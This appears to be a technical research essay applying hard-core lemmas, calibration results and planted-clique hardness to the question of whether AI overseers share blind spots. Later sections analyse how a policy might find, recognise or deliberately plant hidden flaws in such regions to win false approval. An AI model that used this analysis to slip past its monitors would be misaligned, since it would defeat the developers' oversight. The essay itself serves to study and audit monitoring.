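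The simple proof loses a factor of two because it assumes that the committee gets every weak item wrong. Holenstein's improvement changes how the committee counts its votes so that it gets about half of them right. Suppose that the examiner must choose weightings of density at least 2δ, and that the recruiter has a mixture that is right more than half the time, on average, under every such weighting. Let S be the region of density 2δ where the mixture does worst. For each item x, let the lead r(x) be the share of the mixture that is right minus the share that is wrong. Let φ be the largest lead in S, which is positive because the average lead in S is positive. Every item outside S has a lead of at least φ.

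Holenstein's committee accepts an item with a probability that rises linearly with the margin of the vote. This is equivalent to drawing a threshold t at random between −φ and φ and accepting x if the margin is above t. Outside S, the lead is large enough that the committee is right for any t. Inside S, it is right with probability at least 1/2 + r(x)/(2φ). Since the average of r(x) over S is positive, the committee is right on more than half of S, so its failure rate is below half of 2δ, or δ. Some fixed threshold does at least as well as the average over random ones, which is why the easy case needs a threshold t and not just a majority.

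A numerical example shows the difference. Let δ be 1%, so that S contains 2% of the items, and suppose that half of the items in S are acceptable. On 90% of the acceptable items in S and 90% of the unacceptable ones, 49% of the mixture is right. On the rest of S, 69% is right, so the average over S is 51%. Outside S, at least 69% is right on every item. A majority vote is wrong on 90% of S, so its failure rate is 1.8%. If the committee accepts only when the margin is above 0.1, it rejects every item on which the mixture is split 49% to 51%. It is then right about every unacceptable item in S but still wrong about 90% of the acceptable ones, so its failure rate falls to 0.9%.

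Gopalan and colleagues trace the factor of two to a difference between two ways of scoring a committee. The failure rate counts 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Hinge loss, a penalty common in machine learning, is max(0, 1 − s(x)f(x)), where s(x) is the committee's weighted score for the item. A committee whose score is 0 has a hinge loss of 1, but it would be wrong only half the time if it settled the item with a coin flip. More generally, one can turn any score into a verdict whose expected error is at most half the hinge loss. They also prove that the greatest density of a hard-core weighting equals the smallest value, over all weighted votes, of the hinge loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute voting weights. If every such vote has a failure rate of at least δ, its hinge loss is at least 2δ, so a hard-core weighting of density 2δ exists.

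### From a weighting to a set

A blind spot in the ordinary sense is a set, so each item is either in it or not. Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012), in *6.842 Randomness and Computation*, turn a weighting μ into a set S by randomized rounding, which includes each item x in S independently with probability μ(x). The expected density of S is the density of μ. If there are very many items, an overseer's accuracy on S will almost certainly be close to its accuracy under μ, because the random differences average out.

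The same S has to work against every overseer in the class, which may be huge. The proof therefore takes the probability that the tosses favour a given overseer by more than a small tolerance, and adds up these probabilities over all overseers. If the total is below 1, some set S favours none of them by more than the tolerance. Holenstein's version covers circuits of up to 2ⁿγ²d²/(64n) gates, where n is the number of bits in an item, d is the density of the weighting and γ is the tolerance. For a density of 2% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 17 gates for 40-bit items and about 12 million gates for 60-bit items.

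Most requests to an AI system are much longer than 60 bits, but Holenstein's calculation also treats all items as equally likely. If a single command made up 10% of an overseer's traffic and had weight 0.2, no set could include just a fifth of it. For traffic dominated by a few frequent items, the lemma may therefore give only a weighting rather than a set.

### The size of the committee

The committee in the easy case is usually too big to belong to C. A committee of 1,382 circuits needs 1,382 times as many gates as one member, plus some more to count the votes. For circuits, the lemma therefore relates two size limits. Suppose every circuit with up to s gates is wrong on at least a fraction δ of items. Then there is a set with density proportional to δ on which every circuit with up to about sε²/log(1/δ) gates is right at most 1/2 + ε of the time. With δ at 1% and ε at 0.1, the second limit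 is several hundred times smaller than s, ignoring constant factors.

The known proofs differ widely in this loss. According to Kumar, Holenstein's proof gives a denser set but lowers the gate limit to about sε²/n, a much greater loss when items are long. Gopalan and colleagues state the density of 2δ with the smaller committee, but for a weighting rather than a set. Another proof uses multicalibration, which requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups of items. It also reaches 2δ, but *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) puts the number of calls to members of the class at O(1/(ε¹²δ⁶)). For the same δ and ε, that is 10²⁴ before constant factors.

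In *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024), Blanc, Hayderi, Koch and Tan proved that losing a factor of ε² in circuit size is unavoidable when δ is a constant, for a limited range of circuit sizes. Kumar gave a shorter proof that covers nearly all sizes. His example labels each item using only a few of its bits, with a random label for each pattern of those bits. Such a labelling can be δ-hard for circuits of size s, yet for every distribution of items there is a circuit of size proportional to sε² with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + ε. There need not, therefore, be a shared region for circuits much larger than this. Whether the factor log(1/δ) is also necessary remains open.

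In the usual statement, the weighting can also change with ε. A weighting that limits one set of overseers to 60% accuracy may include some trivial items that let much smaller overseers reach 51%. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) addresses this with a minimax theorem that gives a single distribution hard at every level of accuracy above one half, and uses the theorem to prove a stronger hard-core lemma.

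### A boosting run that gets stuck

Impagliazzo's own proof builds the committee one member at a time. In *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, Klivans and Servedio showed that this method is a form of boosting. Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one by focusing each new predictor on items the earlier ones got wrong.

The procedure starts by giving every item weight 1. Each round adds to the committee an overseer from C whose accuracy under the current weighting is at least 1/2 + ε, and recalculates the weights. Let N(x) be the number of committee members that are right on x minus the number that are wrong. The new weight is 1 if N(x) is zero or negative, 0 if N(x) is at least 1/(εδ), and 1 − εδN(x) in between. Items that the committee gets wrong therefore keep their full weight, and only those it judges correctly by a wide margin are ignored in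 the next round.

If the density falls below δ, the committee is complete. Its majority vote can be wrong only on items with weight 1, which make up less than δ of the total. But the run may stop earlier because no overseer in C reaches 1/2 + ε under the current weighting. Since the density is still at least δ, that weighting is hard-core and proves the hard case, just as the examiner's weighting does in the game.

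Impagliazzo's procedure ends within O(1/(ε²δ²)) rounds, or about a million for δ at 1% and ε at 0.1, ignoring constant factors. In *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, Barak, Hardt and Kale reduced this to O(log(1/δ)/ε²), which is a few hundred for the same values. Whenever the density falls too low, their algorithm scales up all the weights, capping each at 1, until the density is approximately δ again.

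### A parity example

Suppose that an AI system submits programs for review. For 98% of them, a test result at the top of the file shows whether the program is acceptable. The other 2%, the region S, have no test result. Each of these programs passes a number through 20 steps, any of which may reverse its sign, and the program is acceptable only if the sign comes out unchanged. Let bᵢ be 1 if step i reverses the sign and 0 if it does not. The true label depends on the parity of these bits, that is, on whether their sum is even or odd:

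f(x) = (−1)^(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀)

Each bit is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. An overseer in C can read the test result and any 19 of the 20 steps, and may reason about them in any way.

The unread step is equally likely to reverse the sign or leave it alone, whatever the other 19 steps contain, so the program is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. Every overseer in C is therefore right on exactly half of S, no better than if it had read no steps. Kumar mentions parity for the same reason, since a circuit that reads only some of the bits has no correlation with it.

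The best overseers in C are always right when there is a test result, so they fail 1% of the time, the same as the concentrated overseer. Every other overseer in C fails more often, so the task is exactly 1%-hard. The region S is a hard-core set with density 2%, or 2δ, and ε = 0. If S were enlarged, it would no longer be hard-core with ε = 0. For example, adding tested programs amounting to another 2% of all items would make the best overseers right on 75% of the enlarged region.

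The example depends on each step having a 50% chance of reversing the sign. If the chance were only 10%, an overseer could read 19 of the 20 steps, guess that the last one doesn't reverse the sign, and be right on 90% of S. With j unread steps, the best guess is right with probability (1 + 0.8ʲ)/2. An overseer that could read only ten steps would be right on about 55% of S, and S would again be a hard-core set, with ε about 0.054.

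This example limits how much an overseer can read. A circuit with fewer than 80 gates can compute the parity of 20 bits, so a limit on circuit size would make this task hard only if the limit were very small.

A committee of overseers from C can succeed on S by majority vote, even though each member is right only half the time. The 20 steps have 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty subset and the full one. The committee has one overseer for each subset except the full one, and each overseer accepts a program if its subset contains an odd number of reversals. For any program with at least one reversal, exactly half of all the subsets contain an odd number. If the total number of reversals is even, the full subset isn't one of these, so 524,288 members accept the program and 524,287 reject it. If the total is odd, the full subset is one of them, so 524,287 members accept and 524,288 reject.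 The committee is therefore right by a single vote on every program in S except those with no reversals, which every member wrongly rejects.

So both cases of the lemma can hold for the same task if ε is small enough to allow a committee of a million. But if all the overseers are unable to read the same step, any vote among them is a function of the other 19 steps and is right on exactly half of S, no matter how many overseers take part.

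## What the lemma says about a real overseer

In the parity example, a rule about how much each overseer can read guarantees the shared region. Developers of a real overseer usually know only its measured failure rate. If that rate is 1%, the construction from the previous section always gives a region of density 2% where the overseer is at chance. The region combines the errors with an equal number of correct verdicts, and whoever builds it can choose those correct verdicts freely. They could choose only verdicts on short Python scripts, or only verdicts from the same week. Even the uniform overseer has such a region after one pass over the items, and its errors would fall elsewhere on a second pass. Developers who find such a region therefore learn nothing beyond the failure rate.

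The lemma has a stronger conclusion, that a single region can be a blind spot for every overseer in a class, and it needs a stronger premise than a measured failure rate.

### From a measured rate to a hard task

An audit that finds a failure rate of 1% shows that the task is at most 1%-hard. Applying the lemma requires evidence that no overseer in the class does better. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers' failure rate did not show how hard the commands were to recognize, since the classifier caught most of them. The classifier's failure rate also does not show that a better classifier would miss as many.

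The premise must also cover larger overseers than the conclusion does. As with the circuits in the previous section, if the premise holds up to size s, the region is hard only up to a size of about s divided by

ln(1/δ)/ε²

ignoring constant factors. With δ at 1%, this expression is about 74 for ε = 0.25, 460 for ε = 0.1 and 46,000 for ε = 0.01. As a rough illustration, count an overseer's size in calls to one AI model. To conclude that all one-call overseers share a region where none is right more than 60% of the time, developers would have to know that no scheme using 460 calls gets its failure rate below 1%. A test of one-call overseers can't establish this.

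For most judging tasks, nobody can currently prove such a premise about general circuits. Kumar describes how this difficulty held up even the mathematical study of the lemma. Showing that the loss of size is real seemed to require a specific function that provably needs large circuits, and finding one looked as hard as a breakthrough in complexity theory. Mathematicians instead used random labels, which are hard for nearly any circuit but don't correspond to a particular task. The premise is easier to prove when overseers lack information they need, as in the parity example. Otherwise it remains an assumption, and the best evidence for it would be a long record of failed attempts to build a better overseer.

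### Overseers near the size limit

Part of the gap between premise and conclusion is unavoidable, and the reason is easiest to see with overseers that work from a stored table.

Suppose the true labels are random, so that the only way to know them is to store them. An overseer with a complete table is always right. A smaller overseer divides the items into groups of 16 and stores only the more common label in each group. Its table is one-sixteenth as long, and it is right about 60% of the time, because 16 random labels usually don't split evenly. With groups of about 1,600 items, it is right about 51% of the time. Cutting the advantage over chance by a factor of ten therefore makes the table a hundred times shorter, which is where the ε² comes from.

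This table alone would not beat chance on every region. Someone who knew the groups could choose a region with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items from each group, where the stored labels would be no better than guesses. Kumar prevents this by first reversing the labels on about half of the items, in a random-looking pattern that a small circuit can compute. The overseer stores the more common label in each group after the reversal and undoes the reversal when it gives a verdict. For any region, at least one of the available patterns leaves enough groups unbalanced. So every region has some small overseer that beats chance on it, but different regions may need different overseers.

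His example uses labels that are hard on all items, but it can be adapted to an overall failure rate of 1%. In the adapted version, 4% of items have random labels of this kind, chosen so that no overseer up to size s is right on more than 75% of them, and a test result determines the labels of the other 96%. Every overseer up to size s is then wrong on at least 1% of all items. Yet for any region, some overseer with a size proportional to sε², plus a little for reading the test result, is right on at least 1/2 + ε of it.

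For δ at 1% and ε at 0.1, the lemma guarantees a shared region for overseers up to about 1/460 of the limit. The example rules out any general guarantee for overseers above about 1/100 of the limit. Both figures ignore constant factors. It is unknown whether a general guarantee is possible between these two sizes, because nobody knows whether the factor ln(1/δ) is necessary.

This matters for the overseers developers care about most. If a company's best overseer is close to the best its computing budget allows, the premise may hold for overseers of that size, but the conclusion applies only to much smaller ones. The best overseer could still have a serious blind spot. In the adapted example, even the largest overseers are wrong on at least a quarter of the items with random labels, 25 times the average rate. Those items are a blind spot for all of them, but they are not a hard-core set at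 ε = 0.1.

### What density means for an audit

A random sample of 228 items from ordinary traffic has a 99% chance of including at least one item from a region of density 2%. The lemma therefore describes a quite different kind of failure from Christiano's example of an agent that fails on one phrase, which ordinary traffic might never contain. Such a failure could have almost no effect on δ, and the lemma doesn't predict it.

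Sampling from the region does not identify it. The ten or so errors found in an audit of 1,000 items could equally come from a blind spot that other overseers don't share, and nothing distinguishes the correct verdicts inside the region from those outside it.

Comparing several overseers on the same sample would be more informative. Suppose ten overseers each have a failure rate of 1% and all belong to a class with a hard-core set of density 2% and ε = 0.1. Each is wrong on at least 40% of that set, which is 0.8% of all items, so its errors elsewhere cover at most 0.2%. The items that at least one of the ten gets wrong can therefore make up at most 2% + 10 × 0.2% = 4% of the total. If the overseers' errors were independent, the figure would be about 9.6%.

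In an audit of 1,000 items, the difference is between at most about 40 and about 96. A result near 96 would be strong evidence against a shared region of this size. A result below 40 would be weaker evidence for one, because ten overseers with similar training might make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to a limit on size, and another overseer in the class might do well on every item the ten got wrong.

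### Open doubt and hidden errors

An overseer that reports its confidence provides more information than one that only accepts or rejects. Let p(x) be its stated probability that item x is acceptable, and suppose it accepts x when p(x) is at least 1/2. The overseer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often items are acceptable. For example, 90% of the items it gives a probability of 90% are acceptable.

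One can then divide the items into pieces, each containing the items with the same stated probability v. Let b be the smaller of v and 1 − v. This is the share of the piece that has the less common label, so it is also the overseer's failure rate there. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* proves a version of the hard-core lemma for such pieces. If the overseer is multicalibrated with respect to a class C, every piece above a chosen minimum size contains a hard-core region of density

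2b

within that piece. Multicalibration here means that, within a piece, no overseer in C gives verdicts that track the true labels by more than a small tolerance τ. In the hard-core region, no overseer in C is right more often than

1/2 + τ/(2b(1 − b))

The theorem does not assume that the task is hard. Every labelling has such a division, though the regions will be very small for an easy task. If the task is δ-hard for a somewhat larger class, the average of b over all items must be at least δ. Otherwise an overseer in that class could look up which piece an item belongs to, give the more common verdict for that piece, and err on less than a fraction δ of items. The regions together then have a density of about 2δ, as in Holenstein's version of the lemma.

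Here is an invented overseer with a failure rate of 1%. The last column assumes τ = 0.0005.

| Piece | Share of all items | Stated chance that an item is acceptable | Hard-core density within the piece | Hard-core share of all items | Highest accuracy in the region for any overseer in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a reliable automatic test | 9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | no region |
| Looks acceptable | 80% | 99.5% | 1% | 0.8% | 55.0% |
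| Looks unacceptable | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% | 52.5% |
| Unclear | 1% | 50% | 100% | 1% | 50.1% |

The hard-core regions add up to 2% of all items, twice the failure rate. Half of these are the unclear items, where the overseer's stated probabilities show that it is guessing. Developers can use those probabilities to find the unclear items and send them to a better judge, which would remove half of the errors.

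The other half is harder. Most of it lies in the piece that looks acceptable, where one item in 200 is not. The overseer's confidence of 99.5% is correct as an average, but it doesn't show which items are unacceptable. Smaller overseers in C can't pick them out either. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* shows that, within a piece, such an overseer's acceptance rates for acceptable and unacceptable items differ by at most τ/(v(1 − v)), which is about ten percentage points here. So if it accepts 99% of the acceptable items in this piece, it must also accept at least 89% of the unacceptable ones.

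Two overseers with the same overall failure rate of 1% can have different kinds of hard-core region. If an overseer is certain and correct about 98% of items and gives each of the rest a 50% probability of being acceptable, its whole region is open doubt. If it gives every item a 99% probability of being acceptable, and 1% of the items are unacceptable, its whole region is hidden and all its errors are false acceptances.

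The guarantee is also weakest for hidden errors, because the margin τ/(2b(1 − b)) grows as b shrinks. With τ = 0.0005, it reaches 1/2 when b is about 0.0005, and the theorem then allows an overseer in C to be right about everything in the region. (The paper says that the margin also grows as b approaches 1/2, but by its own formula the margin is smallest there.)

### A condition that developers could partly test

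The construction of the region explains how a measured failure rate can sometimes support the conclusion of the lemma. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* gives an explicit weighting. Let y(x) be 1 if x is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Then the weight of x is

μ(x) = |y(x) − p(x)| / max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Every item the overseer gets wrong has weight 1, and every item it gets right has a lower weight that depends on the overseer's confidence. In the piece where v is 99.5%, each unacceptable item has weight 1 and each acceptable item has weight 0.005/0.995, or 1/199. There are 199 times as many acceptable items, so the two groups have equal total weight.

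Like the trivial region at the start of the section, this combines an overseer's errors with an equal amount of correct verdicts. The correct verdicts now come from items about which the overseer was equally confident, so another overseer cannot gain any advantage from knowing the stated probability.

Whether another overseer has some further advantage depends on a second condition. Count a verdict c(x) as 1 if the overseer c accepts x and 0 if it rejects it, and let m be the largest value, over all c in C, of

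|E[c(x) · (y(x) − p(x)) / max(p(x), 1 − p(x))]|

This measures how well any overseer in C can predict whether p(x) is too high or too low. If C includes the overseer that accepts everything, and the reverse of every overseer in C, then no member of C can be right on more than 1/2 + m/E[μ(x)] of the weighted region. When the overseer is calibrated, E[μ(x)] is exactly twice its failure rate.

So a failure rate of 1% implies a shared region of density 2% if the overseer is calibrated and m is small. To keep every overseer in C below 60% accuracy on the region, m must be at most 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. Developers could estimate the expression for a particular c from a sample with known labels, and 10,000 items would give a standard error of roughly 0.001. They can't check every c, so a search that finds no exception would support the conclusion but not prove it.

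Calibration is essential here. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* constructs a predictor whose errors no member of the class can detect with an unweighted version of the same test, even though one member is right on at least 75% of items. Whatever probability this predictor outputs, both labels are equally likely, so its scores are useless. A developer who took its failures as a sign that the task was hard for the whole class would be mistaken.

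According to the same paper, achieving multicalibration to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁶ calls to a learning procedure for C, compared with 1/τ² for calibration and the second condition together. With δ at 1% and ε at 0.1, these two conditions take about a million calls, before constant factors. Standard software can calibrate a model's probabilities, and ordinary training already makes a model's errors somewhat hard for simple rules to predict. But the two conditions limit an overseer's accuracy only over the region as a whole, so the overseer could do well on the hidden part and badly on the unclear part.

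The error rates given earlier for Claude Code's classifier show how little the theorem may guarantee in practice. If one action in a thousand exceeds what the user authorized, about 17% of the actions the classifier blocks are unauthorized, and about 0.017% of those it allows. If these two groups were the pieces of a multicalibrated division, the hard-core region would make up 34% of the blocked actions but only one in 2,900 of the allowed ones.

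The dangerous errors are the unauthorized actions that the classifier allows. To guarantee that no overseer in C is right on more than 60% of the hard-core region among allowed actions, τ would have to be about 0.00003, which makes the bound of 1/τ⁶ more than 10²⁶ calls. The classifier's false-acceptance rate also comes from a small sample. A shared blind spot is possible for errors this rare, but neither the measured rates nor the known theorems give much reason to infer one.

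### Grades instead of yes or no

Many overseers give grades, for example from 1 to 5. Gopalan and colleagues show that the lemma does not extend to these overseers in the obvious way. Even when the task is very hard, there need not be a region where all five grades look equally likely to every overseer in the class.

With five grades, an overseer may be able to rule out one without knowing which of the others is right. If it can always exclude one wrong grade and guesses among the other four, it is wrong three-quarters of the time. But the excluded grade is never the true one, whereas it would be true a fifth of the time if the grades looked random. This holds in every region, so no region makes the five grades look equally likely. The problem doesn't arise with only two verdicts, because ruling out one identifies the right one.

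The failure rate does imply something weaker. If every overseer in a suitably larger class gives the wrong grade to at least a fraction δ of items, there is an alternative set of grades that differs from the true one on at least

kδ/(k − 1)

of items, where k is the number of grades, and that no overseer in C can tell from the true grades beyond a small margin. The alternative grades may involve some randomness. With two verdicts, the formula gives 2δ, and one can produce the alternative by reversing every label in a hard-core set. With five grades and δ at 1%, it gives 1.25%. A developer who had only overseers from C to check a set of reference grades could therefore miss errors in 1.25% of them. The reverse inference is weaker: an alternative that differs on a fraction δ of items shows only that the task is δ/2-hard.

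Gopalan and colleagues also extend the noise-based description of hardness to k grades. They show that adding noise can make the grades look random to every overseer in C while leaving at least 4δ/k of them unchanged. When δ is 1% and k is 5, that is 0.8%. This bound is uninformative, because replacing every grade with a random one would leave 20% of them unchanged by chance. Including that baseline in their calculation raises the bound to (1 + 2δ)/k, or 20.4%, of which the hard part of the task accounts for only 0.4 percentage points.

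The two-verdict lemma remains useful if developers mainly need to know whether an output passes. A grade from 1 to 5 can be split into four yes-or-no questions: whether the output deserves at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If overseers could answer each question with a failure rate below 0.25%, counting the yes answers would give the correct grade on more than 99% of items. So if grading is 1%-hard for overseers large enough to combine four answers, at least one of the questions is 0.25%-hard for slightly smaller overseers. By the two-verdict lemma, that question has a hard-core region of density 0.5% for overseers that are smaller still. The consequences depend on the question. If the pass mark is 3, confusing grades 2 and 3 would let unacceptable outputs through, but confusing grades 4 and 5 would not.

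## Whether a policy could find the region in theory

A hard-core region does more harm than the natural failure rate suggests only if a policy's outputs fall in it more often than natural items do. For training to cause this, the policy must be able to produce such items reliably and must be rewarded for doing so under the overseer's verdicts, though either condition can hold without the other.

### How far the policy has to move

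Because one natural item in 50 already lies in a region of density 2%, the difficulty is in landing there more often. Suppose a policy drafts items from the natural distribution and submits only those that pass some test. If the test passes a share a of the items in the region and a share b of all others, the region's share of the submitted items is

0.02a / (0.02a + 0.98b)

If a test passes items in the region twice as often as other items, the region's share of submitted items rises only from 2% to 3.9%. For that share to reach half, the test must pass items in the region 49 times as often as others. Finding a region this common therefore depends mostly on recognizing which items lie in it.

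The bound given earlier for a debate judge applies to any overseer. If the induced distribution D′ gives no item more than K times its natural probability, the overseer's failure rate on it is

Σ D′(x) p(x) ≤ K Σ D(x) p(x) = Kδ

The concentrated overseer reaches this limit for every K up to 50, at which point all items lie in its coin-flip region. With a cap of K = 50, the policy can choose from the same distributions as the examiner in the minimax game when weightings must have density 2%. If a hard-core region of that density exists, every overseer in the class performs close to chance on some distribution within the cap.

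Some training methods limit K automatically. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is among those N, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in a single sample. Picking the best of ten therefore can't raise a failure rate of 1% above 10%.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap, but developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(D′(x)/D(x)) over items from D′, which is measured in nats. Suppose the starting policy's outputs follow D. The cheapest way to put a share q of outputs in the region leaves the relative frequencies inside and outside it unchanged, and its divergence is

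q ln(q/0.02) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.98)

The divergence is 0.30 nats for a share of 20% and 1.27 nats for a half. Moving entirely into the region raises it to ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, which is less than 0.01 nats per word in a 500-word answer. The divergence also grows slowly as regions get rarer. Confining a policy to one item in a million takes 13.8 nats. A loose divergence penalty therefore doesn't keep a policy out of the region.

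### Who can recognize the region

In the parity example, anyone can recognize the region, because its programs have no test result at the top. A policy could move there immediately, but the overseers could reject every untested program. That would remove all false acceptances in the region, though it would also reject the acceptable programs there, which make up 1% of traffic.

At the other extreme, a hard-core set may be impossible to recognize. *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2022) explains why with a counterexample by Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. Each item is labeled at random, acceptable with probability 99% and unacceptable with probability 1%. No small circuit can pick out the unacceptable items, so the task is about 1%-hard and the lemma guarantees a hard-core set. But the labels don't depend on anything a small circuit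 computes, so about 99% of the items are acceptable in any set of reasonable size that such a circuit can recognize. An overseer that accepts everything is right on about 99% of that set. No set that a small circuit can recognize is therefore hard-core, and a policy limited to small circuits could not aim for the region.

The same four researchers proved that a recognizable set does exist under a weaker requirement. In Hirahara and Shimizu's restatement, a task that is δ-hard for circuits of size s has a set of density at least δ that a circuit of size s can recognize. On that set, no circuit of size up to about δ²εs beats the better of "accept everything" and "reject everything" by more than ε. With δ at 1% and ε at 0.1%, the recognizer may be 100,000 times as large as the overseers, before constant factors. Hirahara and Shimizu treat this gap as a defect because their own proof needs the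 overseers to be larger than the recognizer. In oversight, the gap matches the case that worries people most, where a policy has far more computation than the overseer that judges it.

However, the weaker conclusion allows the rarer label to make up as little as δ/2 of the set, and in the random-label example the set of all items satisfies the theorem trivially. A policy might gain nothing from recognizing such a set.

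### What it takes to construct the region

The minimax proof doesn't show how to compute the region, but a boosting run can produce one. Barak and colleagues' algorithm needs the true label of every item it queries and a procedure that, given a dense enough weighting, returns an overseer that beats chance on it. If the procedure fails on some weighting, that weighting is only a candidate for the hard-core region, because the class may still contain a good overseer that the procedure didn't find. Even after a successful run, a policy can compute a new item's weight only if it has the item's true label and up to a few hundred verdicts.

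A policy stronger than its overseer might know both the true labels and the verdicts the overseer would give. A system that writes a program can run it, or can know that it left a case unhandled, when a reviewer with less time cannot tell. It may also predict verdicts well, especially if the reviewer is part of the same model, as at OpenAI. But ordinary training doesn't carry out a boosting procedure, and its updates depend on the verdicts rather than the true labels. The constructive proofs therefore show that a capable enough system could work out where the region lies, but not whether training would lead it to do so.

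Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, found a limit on such constructions. They studied black-box proofs, which use the overseers' verdicts without looking at how the overseers work. Such a proof must turn the absence of a hard-core set into an accurate judge of the task. Lu and colleagues proved that this requires outside information about the task, called advice. For a class of k overseers, the advice must be at least on the order of

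(1/ε) log₂ k

bits long, even if the procedure has unlimited computing power.

They argue by counting labellings. They choose the overseers at random and form each labelling by majority vote among about 1/ε of them. On any large set, at least one overseer in the voting group matches the labelling better than chance, so none of these labellings has a hard-core set. Yet a great many of them disagree with each other on a large share of items. A procedure that is given the overseers but no information about the labelling can't determine which of these many candidates to approximate.

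This need not contradict the algorithm of Barak and colleagues, which works in a different model, as Lu and colleagues point out. In that model, a powerful helper supplies a suitable overseer for each weighting, and the algorithm can look up true labels as it runs.

The result is a weaker obstacle for a policy than it first appears. Suppose each overseer can be described in 1,000 bits, so that k is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If ε is 0.1, the advice is about 10,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. Each true label supplies at most one bit, so any general procedure of this kind needs at least about 10,000 labels. That rules out a policy with no access to the truth, but a policy that can work out labels for itself could easily collect that many. However, the bound doesn't account for how hard each label is to obtain, which is likely to be the main difficulty for the tasks in question.

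### Feasible hard-core sets

Hirahara and Shimizu's own result covers overseers that have some help in recognizing the region. While judging one item, such an overseer may ask whether certain other items belong to the region. Unlimited questions might make the task easy, so Hirahara and Shimizu allow a question about an item only if a small circuit could work out that item's true label anyway. A hard-core set is feasible if overseers with this help still do little better than chance on it.

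Hirahara and Shimizu proved that every δ-hard task has a feasible hard-core set of density δ, provided there are enough possible items. Their proof uses boosting, and they note that the minimax argument doesn't work here. At each stage, whether an item belongs to the region depends on how many earlier overseers were right about it, so someone who knows the item's label and can reproduce the earlier verdicts can decide whether it belongs. Repeating this argument replaces every question about the region with an ordinary computation.

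The loss in size is enormous. For overseers that ask up to k questions, the size limit shrinks by a factor of

exp((1/(δε))^c · log k)

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. With δ at 1%, ε at 0.1 and two questions, the factor would be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ even if c were only 1. The lemma is useful in their paper because δ and ε stay fixed while the items grow without limit, but it gives no guarantee for any overseer that someone could build.

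It also doesn't provide a way to generate items from the region. For oversight, it implies only that once an item's label is known, deciding whether the item lies in a region built by boosting takes a bounded amount of further computation. Recognizing the region is then hard largely because the original judging task is hard, and a stronger policy may find that task easier than its overseer does.

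### Hard items that are easy to make

A policy that creates items may not need to recognize them, because it can build the answer into them. The planted clique problem is a well-studied example. It starts from a random graph, a set of n points in which each pair is connected with probability 1/2. In the planted version, someone also picks about k of the points at random and connects them all to each other, forming a clique. The task is to tell planted graphs from ordinary ones, but whoever planted the clique already knows the answer.

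When k is well below the square root of n, nobody knows an efficient method that does well. The Planted Clique Hypothesis is the conjecture that none exists. A planted graph has slightly more connections than an ordinary one, so counting them gives a small advantage over guessing. With a million points and a clique of 100, counting is right about 50.14% of the time if half of the graphs are planted.

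Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, asked whether the clique can be hidden better. Their sampler draws a planted graph in the usual way and keeps it with a probability that depends on the graph, discarding a few that would reveal the clique. They choose these probabilities so that low-degree polynomials, a broad family of simple statistics that includes counting connections, have almost the same average on the graphs the sampler keeps as on graphs with no planted clique.

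They proved, without any unproven assumption, that an efficient sampler using this approach can reduce the advantage of all polynomials up to a fixed degree below any chosen target. The sampler makes no graph more than slightly more likely than it was under ordinary planting, so K, in the notation above, is barely more than 1. A policy that starts from a distribution on which simple overseers already do poorly may therefore need to change that distribution very little to defeat them.

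The second result assumes the Planted Clique Hypothesis. Adding more randomness to the sampler's graphs, while roughly preserving the clique's size, makes them hard for every efficient test. For any fixed exponent D, an efficient sampler can produce graphs that all contain a clique of the required size, yet any polynomial-time test has an advantage below 1/n^D for large enough n. Mixing these graphs evenly with ordinary random ones gives a hard-core distribution that anyone can sample, along with the labels.

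Nagda and Raghavendra contrast this with the usual situation for algorithms that must work on inputs of every length without advice. In that setting, the hard-core set in Holenstein's result may depend on the algorithm, but for planted clique a single distribution is hard for all efficient tests.

An AI system that hides a flaw in a long program resembles the person who plants the clique, since it can know the label of an item that it could not have judged from the finished code. This comparison is an inference. The result applies to random graphs as their size grows without limit, and it gives no size at which the guarantee begins to hold. Nobody has shown that flaws in real programs are as well hidden as cliques in random graphs. Still, the comparison removes one reason for reassurance, the idea that hard items must be hard to find, because a policy that can plant flaws might produce such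 items at will.

*Hardness Amplification Beyond Boolean Functions* (Shimizu and Yasunaga, 2026) announces a hard-core lemma for search problems whose answers are unique and easy to check, and lists planted clique as an example. Finding a clique of 100 points among a million may be infeasible, but checking a proposed one requires looking at only 4,950 pairs. So an overseer that can't find a flaw may still be able to confirm it once somebody points it out.

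### Approval inside the region

Being able to reach the region is different from being rewarded for going there. Consider the verdicts that a policy receives once it is inside. Let t be the true-acceptance rate, the share of acceptable items that an overseer accepts, and let u be the false-acceptance rate, the share of unacceptable items that it accepts. If half of the region's items are acceptable, the overseer's accuracy there is

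t/2 + (1 − u)/2 = 1/2 + (t − u)/2

In a hard-core region this is at most 1/2 + ε, so

t − u ≤ 2ε

If the two labels are not exactly balanced, the limit is slightly higher but stays below 4ε. With balanced labels and ε at 0.1, an overseer that accepts 60% of the acceptable items must also accept at least 40% of the unacceptable ones. Its approval is then almost unrelated to whether an item is acceptable. Training on that approval pushes the policy only weakly towards acceptable items in the region, and it does not favour items because they are unacceptable.

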